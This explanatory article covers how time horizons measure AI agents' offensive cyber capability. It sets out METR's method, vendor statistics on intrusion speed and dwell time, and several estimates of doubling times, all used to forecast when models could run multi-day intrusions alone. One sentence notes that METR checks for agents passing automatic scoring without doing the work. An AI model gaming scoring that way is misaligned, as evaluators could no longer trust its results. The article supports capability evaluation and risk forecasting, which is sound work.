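# Projecting AI hacking time horizons to multi-day intrusions

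## Measuring AI agents by how long a task takes a human

A time horizon measures what an AI model can do by how long the same work takes a human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure caught on because it puts weak and strong models on one scale, and because the horizons of the best models have grown exponentially for years, which makes the trend easy to extrapolate. Researchers who study offensive cyber capability (the ability to break into computer systems) have adopted it. They time human experts on hacking tasks, find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, and fit a doubling trend to the results.

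The trend matters mostly for what it might imply about end-to-end intrusions, which are attacks carried from first access to a final goal, such as data theft or control of the network, and can last days or weeks. Forecasters want to predict when a model could manage one alone, and they disagree about whether the trend lets them. Some treat it as a usable forecast. Others think it lags behind what the models can already do, that the time a human needs stops tracking difficulty once an operation runs for days, or that timed tasks omit the hardest parts of an intrusion, such as going unnoticed. All of them start from the same measuring procedure, which the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) devised for software work.

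### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score automatically. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. The longest take many hours, such as an eight-hour task to speed up a trading simulation by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

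The researchers then timed METR's contractors, who had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

The average excludes failed attempts, which matters because only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

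Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, returns the result of each action and keeps it working over many steps. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, so METR first tries out scaffolds on a small practice set. Each attempt has a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write (a token is a word or part of one). A model that runs out of budget fails for a reason unrelated to the task's difficulty, so METR checks for this afterwards. It also checks for attempts where the agent passed the automatic scoring without doing the work.

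Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task and recorded every run as a success or a failure. They then fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the *h* and β that best match the agent's record. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, which is why *h* is called the 50% horizon.

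For a worked example, take an agent with a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length (that is, with logarithms to base 2). To find its 80% horizon, ask what value of *x* makes σ(*x*) equal 0.8. The answer is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. At 0.6 per doubling, the task has to be 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than 3.2 hours. Two to the power 2.31 is about 4.96, and 192 minutes divided by 4.96 is about 39 minutes. The same curve gives a predicted success rate for any other length:

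| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 57 seconds | 99% |
| 39 minutes | 80% |
| 3.2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 31% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 10% |

The example is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. The slope strongly affects how long a task an agent can do reliably. With the same 50% horizon of 3.2 hours, an agent would have an 80% horizon of 73 minutes if the slope were 1.0 and 17 minutes if it were 0.4. The top row of the table also shows why METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many tasks lasting a minute or less, and a handful of broken ones would dominate the result.

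The formula's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount is only roughly true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 models, found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Whether the relationship stays linear for tasks lasting days is a separate dispute.

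A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. According to METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who can retry as often as they like therefore benefits from repetition only on the tasks with mixed results.

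### From horizons to a trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate, so their line runs below the 50% line and nearly parallel to it. With the slope in the worked example, the gap between the lines is 2.31 doublings, so the agent's successors would reach 3.2 hours at 80% reliability about 16 months after the agent reached 3.2 hours at 50%.

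Any single model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Most of that width comes from the choice of tasks, since two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. But a suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for models raises every model's horizon, so it has little effect on the trend's slope.

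The estimated speed of the trend depends on the start date. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less, so the true doubling time should be somewhat longer than 89 days. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) uses METR's data as of 12 October and estimates a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 102 to 154. A doubling time of 207 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 in a year, 129 days by about 7, and 89 days by about 17.

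The largest estimate in that data, for a model released in April 2026, is 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. The 17.4-hour figure is not very reliable. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The problem is saturation, which occurs when models solve nearly every task in a test and the test can no longer measure them. Estimating the length at which an agent fails half the time requires many tasks that the agent fails, and the suite has few tasks that long. The fitted curve therefore depends on a handful of results, and small choices in the analysis change it a lot. Malo and colleagues followed METR's 16-hour threshold and left models above it out of their trend line.

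METR has since lengthened its tasks, and the 17.4-hour figure comes from the older suite. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Longer tasks ease the saturation problem, but the human times for very long tasks are themselves estimates.

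### What changes for hacking tasks

METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks alongside software and machine-learning ones, but measuring a time horizon for hacking requires a separate set of hacking tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different absolute levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. An agent's time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't determine its horizon on hacking tasks.

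The hacking tasks come from two kinds of test. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle, solved by recovering a hidden string. It isolates one skill, and it suits the method well because a person can be timed on it and a computer can check the answer. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines on which an agent can attempt a whole attack, and testers can record how far it gets. A range tests whether an agent can string many steps together, but it is much harder to build and to time people on.

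METR's rule that a task must be a coherent unit of work, which nobody could trivially split up and hand out, matters more for hacking than for software. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and searching a large amount of text for one item can be split up in the same way. By this rule, checking ten thousand machines for the same weakness is a short task however many hours it would take one person, while working through a single network, where each discovery determines what to try next, is a long one.

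A task's length also depends on which human is timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors and a code base's regular maintainers the same problems to fix, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore describes its horizons in terms of someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire. Such a person seems a fair stand-in for an outside intruder, who starts out knowing little about the network, but a poor one for an insider.

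### Three clocks

Many comparisons between a time horizon and other durations are wrong because they confuse the hours a task takes a human with other kinds of time.

Time horizons are measured only in human working time. A "16-hour horizon" refers to tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, or two ordinary working days. Larger units also count only working hours. Malo and colleagues count a working week as 40 hours, a working month as 167 and a working year as 2,000. When Kwa and colleagues projected one-month horizons for some time between mid-2028 and mid-2031, they meant 167 hours of work, whereas a calendar month has about 720 hours.

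METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up. It does not publish exact times, which vary with the setup and with the company serving the model. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may therefore need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 16 hours, and the horizon does not measure how long the agent could be left to work alone.

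Calendar time inside a network runs from the intruder's first access to the end of the operation, including hours when nobody is working. If an intrusion lasts three weeks but contains 20 hours of expert work, it counts as a 20-hour task for comparison with a horizon. The rest is nights, weekends, waiting and deliberate slowness to avoid attention. An agent working five times as fast as a person would need about four hours of running time, but might still have to spread those hours over most of the three weeks if the waiting was unavoidable. Calendar time can also understate the work. Five people working eight-hour days for three days put in 120 hours, so a short operation may involve more work than one that lasts a month.

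## How long real intrusions take

To predict when a model could carry out a whole intrusion, a forecaster needs to know how many hours of expert work an intrusion takes. Security companies publish many figures on how long intrusions last, but these are in calendar time, and converting them to hours of work requires some assumptions. The answer also depends heavily on the kind of intrusion. Some criminals start copying data within minutes of getting in, while spies can stay for more than a year.

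### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists usually describe an intrusion as a series of stages. Two well-known schemes are the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that both grew out of attacks investigators had already seen. They therefore describe how people have broken into networks, and a model might do it differently.

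An intruder usually starts with reconnaissance, learning which systems the target exposes to the internet and who works there. Initial access is the first foothold, often a single machine or one employee's account. That account may not have the rights the intruder needs, so the next step is privilege escalation, or gaining greater rights, ideally an administrator's. Lateral movement means spreading from the first machine to others. The intruder then reaches the goal, such as copying data out (exfiltration), encrypting systems for ransom or taking control of the network. Persistence means keeping access even if a machine restarts or someone changes a password.

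Real intrusions don't follow this order neatly. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 750 cases where the security company helped a client deal with an attack. The intruder was active on two or more kinds of system, such as user accounts, laptops and cloud services, in 87% of the cases, and on four or more in 43%. An intruder who reaches a new kind of system has to do some of the reconnaissance and escalation again.

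Other intruders skip stages. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes espionage groups that break into network equipment and gather intelligence there, without moving on to employees' computers. Criminals also divide the stages among themselves. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly review from Google's incident-response business, 30% of the ransomware cases it investigated in 2025 began with a prior compromise, in which one group had gained the foothold and another group used it. A model that took over the second group's part of the job would not have to break in.

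### What the published figures measure

Three companies publish yearly figures on the pace of intrusions, and each measures a different interval. CrowdStrike (2026) reports breakout time, the time from an intruder's first foothold to movement onto another machine. Palo Alto Networks reports the time from initial compromise to confirmed data theft. Mandiant reports dwell time, which SecurityWeek, a trade news site, defines as the number of days an attacker is in the victim's systems before the victim detects the intrusion.

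| Measure | Stops when | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (criminals only) | the intruder reaches a second machine | mean 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | mean about 48 minutes |
| Time to data theft | the intruder takes data | median 2 days, fastest quarter within 72 minutes | fastest quarter within 285 minutes |
| Dwell time | someone detects the intrusion | median 14 days | median 11 days |

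CrowdStrike's average covers what it calls eCrime, which excludes hackers working for states. By definition it also leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine, so it measures how fast the successful ones moved but not how many got stuck. The 48 minutes for 2024 follows from CrowdStrike's statement that speed rose by 65%.

The title of Palo Alto Networks' announcement of its report includes "Attacks Now 4x Faster", which is true only of the fastest intrusions. The announcement describes 72 minutes as the time in the fastest cases, but the full report shows that it is the time within which the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft. In 2024, 19% of intrusions reached data theft within an hour and 25% within 285 minutes, so only about 6% took between one hour and 285 minutes. In 2025, the share within an hour rose to 22%, so only three more percentage points were needed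 to reach 25%, and the time for the fastest quarter fell to 72 minutes. A small increase in the share of very fast intrusions therefore produced the fourfold change in the headline. The typical intrusion seems not to have sped up much, since Palo Alto Networks' *Every Second Matters* (2024) had already put the median at two days.

Dwell time depends on the defenders' skill as well as the intruder's plans, and some intruders end it by revealing themselves. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, and 14% of all its cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek, but has risen in the last two years. Mandiant thinks the latest rise is probably due to the number of espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired at foreign companies under false identities. Espionage groups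 rose from 8% to 16% of the groups it observed. A larger share of long cases would raise the median even if no kind of intrusion lasted longer than before.

### Which intrusions get counted

Mandiant's and Palo Alto Networks' figures come from cases that clients hired them to investigate. The figures leave out intrusions that a company's staff stopped early on their own, so they describe intruders who got far enough to cause serious trouble. METR's task lengths are similarly selective because they average only the attempts in which a person succeeded.

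The selection also leaves out undetected intrusions. Some of those may be very long, so the typical stay of a spy could well be longer than the published figure. Even when someone discovers a long intrusion, the evidence of how it began may be gone. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, while Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders plant on network equipment to keep their access, averaged 393 days.

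The client lists differ too. Palo Alto Networks says its cases lean towards larger organisations with more mature security, and about 65% of the victims were headquartered in the United States. It also says it gave extra weight to cases showing new trends. The two companies report different figures for how intruders get in. Palo Alto Networks traced 22% of intrusions to phishing (tricking someone into handing over access) and 22% to software vulnerabilities, while Mandiant traced 32% to vulnerabilities, 11% to phishing by phone and 6% to phishing by email. Some of that gap may come from how each company classifies its cases, but the gap is still a reason not to treat either set as representative of all intrusions.

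CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't say how many intrusions its 29-minute figure is based on. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also sell tools for catching intruders quickly, and both put the speed of attacks in the titles of their announcements. The numbers may still be right, but these are reasons to give the medians more weight than the record times.

### Fast extortion and slow espionage

The 14-day median dwell time combines two very different kinds of operation. Kutscher describes a clear split in 2025 between criminals seeking immediate impact and espionage groups and insiders trying to stay as long as possible.

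Extortionists get paid only after the victim knows about the attack, so they have little reason to stay hidden once they have stolen the data or locked the systems. Most of these attacks seem to take hours or days. Some have become simpler because threatening to publish stolen data can be enough to get paid, without encrypting anything. Palo Alto Networks found encryption in 78% of its extortion cases in 2025, down from 92% in 2024. Other attacks have come to take more work. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now go after backups and the systems that manage accounts and virtual machines, so that the victim can't recover without paying. Attackers affected backups in 26% of Palo Alto Networks' extortion cases.

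Espionage is worth more the longer it lasts, because the victim keeps producing new information. Mandiant reported a median dwell time of 122 days for espionage. Palo Alto Networks describes a campaign that lasted a year, in which the intruders compromised companies that run IT systems for others.

North Korean IT workers also had a median dwell time of 122 days, but that is a poor measure of technical endurance. Their access comes with the job, so the figure is closer to a length of employment than to the length of a hacking operation.

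### Waiting and working

Hand-offs between criminal groups show how much an intrusion's calendar time can differ from its hours of work. According to Mandiant, the median time between one group gaining access and a second group receiving it fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Groups used to sell access on underground markets, but now the first group often works directly with the second and installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Some of the work moved earlier, but most of the eight hours was presumably idle time, so removing it shortened the intrusion without making it easier.

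Espionage involves much more waiting. One person working full time over 122 days would put in about 700 hours, while someone who spent an hour on the operation each working day would put in 87. Both would appear in Mandiant's data as 122-day intrusions.

The figures can also understate the work, because they count only the time after first access. An intruder who steals data in an hour may have spent weeks choosing the target, preparing tools and finding a way in. CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before their public disclosure, so in those cases someone had to discover the weakness or buy knowledge of it. More work follows the theft, such as sorting the data or negotiating a ransom. Palo Alto Networks notes that much of this happens on the attackers' own machines, where investigators can't see it.

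Palo Alto Networks says that attackers use AI to try hundreds of targets in parallel and then concentrate on the promising ones, and that running ransomware at scale takes less and less human time. If so, the hours criminals now spend will understate how long the same work would take a person without AI, which is what a time horizon is supposed to measure. But Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, so most of the cases behind these statistics probably still involved a good deal of human work.

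### Three thresholds in working hours

The best evidence on labour would come from professional red teams, which companies hire to attack them under agreed rules, because these teams can log their hours on real networks. The incident figures allow only rough estimates of labour. The three thresholds below are therefore round numbers for comparison with a time horizon, not measured lengths of actual intrusions.

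| Threshold | One way to reach it | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | one person working ten hours a day for two days, the median time to data theft | stealing data from one organisation and demanding money for it |
| 40 hours (a working week) | one person for five days, or four people for one ten-hour day | ransomware across a large organisation, including its backups |
| 167 hours (a working month) | one person for 82 minutes a day over 122 days | a modest espionage operation |

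The 20-hour figure could easily be too high or too low. Four people working the same two days would put in 80 hours, while one person who broke in, left and came back a day later to copy the files might work for only two or three. The 40-hour figure allows for the extra work of reaching many systems and disabling backups, but no source gives a separate labour time for that work. For espionage, 167 hours is probably too low for a well-staffed operation, since one full-time operator would pass it in just over four weeks. It may be too high for an intruder who mostly leaves a backdoor in place. It comes to about 25 minutes a day over the 393-day average of the BRICKSTORM cases.

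These errors affect a forecast less than their size suggests, because time horizons grow by doubling. Going from 20 hours to 167 takes about three doublings. If a data theft takes 40 hours of work instead of 20, a forecast based on the lower figure will be early by one doubling time, which is 89 days on METR's fastest estimate and 207 on its original one. An error of a factor of eight, roughly the gap between the estimates for the two ways of staffing a 122-day espionage operation, shifts the forecast by three doubling times.

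Many harmful intrusions take far less than 20 hours once the intruder is inside. In 22% of Palo Alto Networks' cases the intruder had taken data within an hour, and in one of CrowdStrike's the theft began within four minutes of first access. Intruders are often this fast because they have valid credentials. Palo Alto Networks attributes 65% of initial access to techniques that exploit identity, such as logging in with a stolen account. An intruder who already has the right account may need to do little more than find and copy the data.

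A large campaign also doesn't have to be a long task. In one case that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers stole companies' customer records through the access those companies had granted to a sales tool. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work, so a theft like that counts as a short task repeated for each victim. Compromising the tool's supplier beforehand may have been a much longer task.

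## The case that cyber time horizons follow a steady doubling trend

To turn a threshold in working hours into a date, a forecaster needs the current time horizon on hacking tasks and its growth rate. Three projects have estimated both. They put the doubling time at about 5 months, 5.7 months and 4.7 months, although they used different tasks, obtained human completion times in different ways and gave the models different budgets. People who treat the trend as a usable forecast rely mainly on this agreement. The projects agree much less about the horizon itself, with estimates ranging from minutes to hours.

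### Peters's first estimate

Sean Peters, a software engineer, made the earliest of the three estimates in July 2025 as a self-funded hobby project. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), he applied METR's procedure to 552 tasks from five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). He estimated that the shortest task would take an expert under a second and the longest 25 hours.

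| Benchmark | Tasks | Longest task | What the model has to do | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 30 seconds | write or complete one terminal command | Peters did some by hand and estimated the rest |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 minutes | turn an English instruction into a command | estimates, with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 minutes | solve CTFs written for school students | estimates, with AI help |
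| NYUCTF | 50 | 6 hours | solve CTFs from a university competition | estimates, with AI help |
| CyBench | 40 | 25 hours | solve CTFs from competitions around the world | the fastest team's time |

Only the CyBench times come from people competing to solve the puzzles. They are the fastest team's times, and its members may have worked in parallel. For the three benchmarks in the middle of the table, Peters estimated some times himself, asked Claude 4 Opus to estimate more, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. He had no security professional to help, and he relied more on the AI as the tasks got longer.

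Peters fitted METR's logistic curve, which comes from item response theory, the method exam designers use to compare students who took different tests. The curve can place models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) on one scale, provided the tasks range from very easy to very hard, which is why Peters added so many one-line commands.

He tested nine models and fit the trend to the seven he considered state of the art. Each model made one attempt at each task. On CTFs, it could make at most 15 or 25 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command), a tight limit for a puzzle that took the fastest team many hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019. The line fits well on a logarithmic scale, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit).

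The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trend probably measures command-line fluency in the early models and skill at CTF puzzles in the later ones. GPT-2 and GPT-3 can only continue a text, so Peters gave them a score of zero on every CTF without running them. Their horizons depend entirely on terminal commands, many of which have little to do with hacking. The newer models' horizons depend much more on CTFs, since no task in the two command benchmarks takes longer than four minutes.

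The benchmarks are public, and Peters thinks many of their tasks were almost certainly in the models' training data. Analyses he cites found that this contamination raised scores by up to about 14 percentage points on some tests and not at all on others. Contamination could affect the trend's slope as well as its level, because a model can only have memorised solutions published before its training. Models also searched the web for published solutions until Peters restricted their network access.

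OpenAI's small model o4-mini came out slightly ahead of its larger o3 and of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters checked the logs, found no obvious errors and attributed the ranking to chance, since results from a single attempt per task can be noisy. Another possible cause is that he used o4-mini to grade the answers on the two command benchmarks, which hold about two-thirds of the tasks, so it was grading its own work there. The ranking hardly affects the trend, because o4-mini was one of the two models he left out of the fit.

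### Lyptus Research's larger study

Peters reports in *Evaluating model attack selection and offensive cyber horizons* that grants he received through Manifund, a charitable funding site, led to the formation of Lyptus Research, a small non-profit research group in Australia. The second series of measurements therefore shares an author and most of its benchmarks with the first, and is more an improved version of it than an independent check.

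The improvements address the main faults of the original. All of Peters's tasks longer than a few minutes had been CTFs, which he called a narrow slice of real offensive work. Peters and his colleague Jack Payne therefore planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real vulnerabilities in real software. They also planned three to five attempts per task, more models, and time estimates from a security professional, though they ended up with ten professionals. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a recruitment notice, offered the professionals paid work on tasks matched to their skills. Specialists presumably work faster in their own speciality than an average professional, which would shorten the measured task lengths and lower the models' horizons.

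Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted Lyptus's research note in his newsletter, *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026). He describes a study of 15 models, from GPT-2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven benchmarks, with a new dataset of 291 tasks, each with a transcript of someone completing it and a time estimate that professionals helped to calibrate. The study found 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across models released since 2024. The two leading models were above both trend lines.

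According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-2's horizon was about 30 seconds, and the models could use up to two million tokens per attempt. Going from 30 seconds to Opus 4.6's 3.2 hours takes 8.6 doublings. GPT-2's full version came out in November 2019 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the horizon doubled every 8.7 months on average. This is a little faster than the fitted 9.8 months, as expected when the last models are above the fitted line.

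Lyptus's long-run figure does not support Peters's five-month doubling time, though the two studies cover nearly the same years. A line that reaches six minutes in mid-2025 and doubles every five months would start at about 0.03 seconds when GPT-2 came out, and Lyptus's starting point is about a thousand times higher. Most of the disagreement about the long-run rate therefore probably comes from how each study treated the oldest models, which could hardly attempt a hacking task. The rate since 2024 avoids this problem because every model released since then can at least attempt the CTFs. So Lyptus's 5.7-month doubling time since 2024 is much better evidence than Peters's five months, and the two numbers are close partly by coincidence.

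The study also found that GLM-5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Using different tasks, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar gap for a later version, GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months earlier. If these gaps persist, a forecast for the leading closed models also applies to open ones, with a delay of about one doubling time. This matters for intrusions because a company can monitor and restrict the use of a closed model, but has little control over a model that an attacker runs privately.

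### AISI's series

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, tests leading models, often before their release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives two estimates of how fast cyber time horizons are growing. AISI measured models on "narrow tasks", self-contained problems that each test a particular skill, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), attacking websites, or breaking encryption. Some tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, while others need deep expertise. The longest takes an expert 12 hours.

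AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, so its human times have a firmer basis than Peters's, and probably than Lyptus's. It reports 80% horizons, which are closer than 50% horizons to the reliability an attacker would need. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI gives models 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In other published results on its narrow tasks, it averaged over ten attempts for models up to Claude Opus 4 and five for later ones, whereas Peters had only one attempt.

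AISI keeps the token budget low and the scaffold simple so that it can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026. It acknowledges that this understates what the newer models can do. For estimating a trend, consistency matters more than getting the best out of each model, but a fixed budget can still distort the slope if newer models make better use of extra tokens.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one. AISI calls this an acceleration, but the May post does not give the starting date for the November estimate, so some of the difference may come from fitting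 a different period.

AISI tested whether the 4.7-month doubling time depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn and refitting the line. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. But this test cannot detect errors that affect all the models. For instance, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI, every strong model benefits. The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months is therefore narrower than the real uncertainty.

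The record also covers only about fifteen months, from late 2024 to February 2026, or about three doublings. AISI calls the exponential curve an imperfect model, not a prediction or a fixed law. Two models tested after February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than a 4.7-month doubling time implied, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Their horizons were also hard to measure because they solved nearly all of the longest tasks.

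AISI has since become more confident about the direction. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI wrote on 1 December that progress since April had been striking and that nothing suggested the acceleration would slow down. The article reports no new doubling time. A supporter of the trend can accept that the rate has changed since 2019, and perhaps again in 2026. The forecast depends on growth continuing at the recent rate or faster for long enough to matter. AISI has revised its estimate once so far, towards faster growth.

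### The three series and METR's

The table sets the hacking series beside METR's, which consists mostly of software tasks. METR's doubling times appear in months for comparison.

| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552, from five benchmarks | 291, with seven benchmarks | AISI's own narrow tasks | 170 in the original suite |
| Source of human times | mostly estimates with AI help, some fastest-team times | estimates with help from ten professionals | timed experts for over a third, expert estimates for the rest | timed contractors for most tasks |
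| Budget per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTFs | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens | a token cap, with checks for failures it causes |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% | 50% and 80% |
| Example of a horizon | 6 minutes, best models of mid-2025 | 3.2 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | about 5 months | 9.8 months | none given | 6.8 months |
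| Doubling time since 2024 | none given | 5.7 months | 4.7 months | 2.9 to 4.2 months |

METR's range in the last row comes from two analyses of its data. METR's January estimate was 89 days, or 2.9 months, before the correction that should lengthen it somewhat. AISI fitted METR's 80% horizons from September 2024 onwards, starting with OpenAI's first reasoning model, and got 4.2 months, or 4.0 if it included Mythos Preview. The two results differ by more than a month although they describe much the same models on METR's tasks. Differences of that size can come from the choice of models, the success rate or the starting date, so the gap between AISI's 4.7 months and Lyptus's 5.7 means little.

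The best support for the trend is that AISI and METR found nearly the same doubling time since late 2024, at 80% reliability, even though they wrote their own tasks, timed different people and tested mostly different skills. Comparing Peters with Lyptus adds little, for the reasons already given. Peters also overstates the agreement when he says his doubling time of five months "almost matches" METR's seven, because over a year the horizon grows 5.3-fold with a five-month doubling time and 3.3-fold with a seven-month one.

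All four series cover the same models, almost all of them produced by the same few companies. Peters suggests that the software and hacking trends have the same causes, such as larger training runs, better training methods and more computation used for each answer. These shared causes are a reason to expect hacking horizons to keep rising along with software horizons. They also make the agreement between the series weak evidence of how long the growth will last, because all four would flatten together if one of the causes weakened.

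### Why supporters care more about the slope than the level

Newer models explain only a small part of the gap between Peters's six-minute horizon and Lyptus's 3.2 hours. Peters's horizon applies to mid-2025 and Lyptus's to February 2026, about eight months later. At five months per doubling, six minutes would have grown to only about 18 minutes, roughly a tenth of what Lyptus measured. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the larger budgets, the different tasks and the new human times.

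Supporters of the trend can accept an error of that size because, like an error in the length of an intrusion, it shifts a forecast by a fixed number of doublings. Write the horizon at date *T* as

$$h(T) = h_0 \cdot 2^{(T-T_0)/D}$$

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the starting date *T*₀ and *D* is the doubling time. Suppose the researchers have made every task look *k* times shorter than it really is, perhaps by timing unusually fast people. Every model's horizon then comes out *k* times too short as well. On a logarithmic scale the whole line moves down by the same distance and *D* does not change. The forecast for any given threshold is late by *D* × log₂ *k*. For a tenfold error and a doubling time of 4.7 months, that is about 16 months, whether the threshold is a day of work or a year.

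An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead one forecasts. If two forecasts agree about today's horizon, but one uses AISI's November estimate of 8 months and the other its February estimate of 4.7, the faster forecast is twice as high after one year. After three years it is nine times as high, with 202-fold growth rather than 23-fold. It is therefore reasonable to worry more about the rate than about today's level when forecasting several years ahead, but over a year or so a tenfold error in the level matters more than the difference between these two rates.

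The argument only works if the error is about the same for short and long tasks, and Peters's times may not meet that condition. A commenter pointed out that the fastest team's time is shorter than a typical expert's. Peters agreed that this could largely explain why his horizons were so far below METR's, since he had also used those times as reference points for his other CTFs. But he timed the one-line commands separately. If his estimates are too short for the CTFs but not for the commands, the error changes the shape of the trend as well as its height.

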